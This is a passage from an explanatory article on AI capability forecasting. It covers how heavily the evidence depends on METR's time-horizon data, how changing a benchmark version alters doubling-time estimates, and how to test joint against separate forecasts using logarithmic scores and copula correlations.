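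Much of the evidence also comes from METR's time-horizon programme, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%). Costa calculates that the audit's sources are equivalent to fewer than two equally represented sources. If METR's tasks favour certain skills, every forecast that uses them will share the error, as the polls shared an error in 2016.

Changes to a benchmark can also change a forecast. Seven systems had scores on both the old and the new version of METR's test, and a doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Switching versions would therefore shorten a doubling time of 5.5 months to about 4.6 months, with no change in the AI. When the AI Futures Project switched to the new version in April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They had other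 reasons, including results from new models, but the change of test could account for more than half of the revision. The new version may be more accurate, and seven systems are too few to measure the difference precisely. Costa estimates that about 31 would be needed to detect a change of 10%.

The audit covers a chosen sample, and developers have private data that might fill some of the gaps. For outsiders, though, the gaps make joint forecasts harder to build than separate ones, because a joint forecast needs overlapping records of different capabilities rather than a good record of just one.

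### How to test a joint forecast

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether joint forecasts of AI capabilities predict better than separate ones. The backtest by Pimpale and colleagues comes closest, but it shows only that a shared measure can improve separate forecasts.

A fair test would give both sides the same separate forecasts, so they differed only in how they linked the capabilities. It would then score their forecasts of the combinations. A common choice is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

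In the example of OpenAI's risk ratings, both ratings rose. The forecast with a correlation of 0.5 had assigned this a probability of 25% and the independent forecast 18%, so the correlated forecast scores better. If only the cyber rating had risen, the independent forecast would have scored better, because it assigned that outcome 42% and the correlated forecast 35%. A single result like this is very weak evidence about which method predicts better.

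For arrival dates, the comparison uses how much more likely the joint forecast made the actual pair of dates. If a normal copula with correlation r is correct, its average advantage over independence is

average gain per pair = −½ ln(1 − r²)

and the gain varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of r. To expect an average gain of two standard errors, a test needs about 48 pairs of capabilities if the correlation is 0.5, but only five if it is 0.9. A strong link should therefore show up quickly, while a moderate one could take years to confirm.

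Those numbers are valid only if the pairs are independent, and AI capabilities aren't. If a new training method brings forward 20 benchmarks in the same year, counting them as ten separate successes for the joint forecast will greatly exaggerate the evidence. It would be better to repeat the test over several periods, with the forecasts frozen at the start of each.

Researchers could test this now on old benchmark scores. They could fit both kinds of forecast to the data available in January 2024, score them on how well they predicted which benchmarks models mastered over the following year and in what order, then move forward a year and repeat. They would have to choose the methods without using the later results, which is hard for anyone who remembers them. Even if joint forecasts clearly did better, that would only show that they predict benchmarks better, and benchmarks may be linked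 to each other differently from how a real dangerous capability is linked to the oversight meant to catch it.
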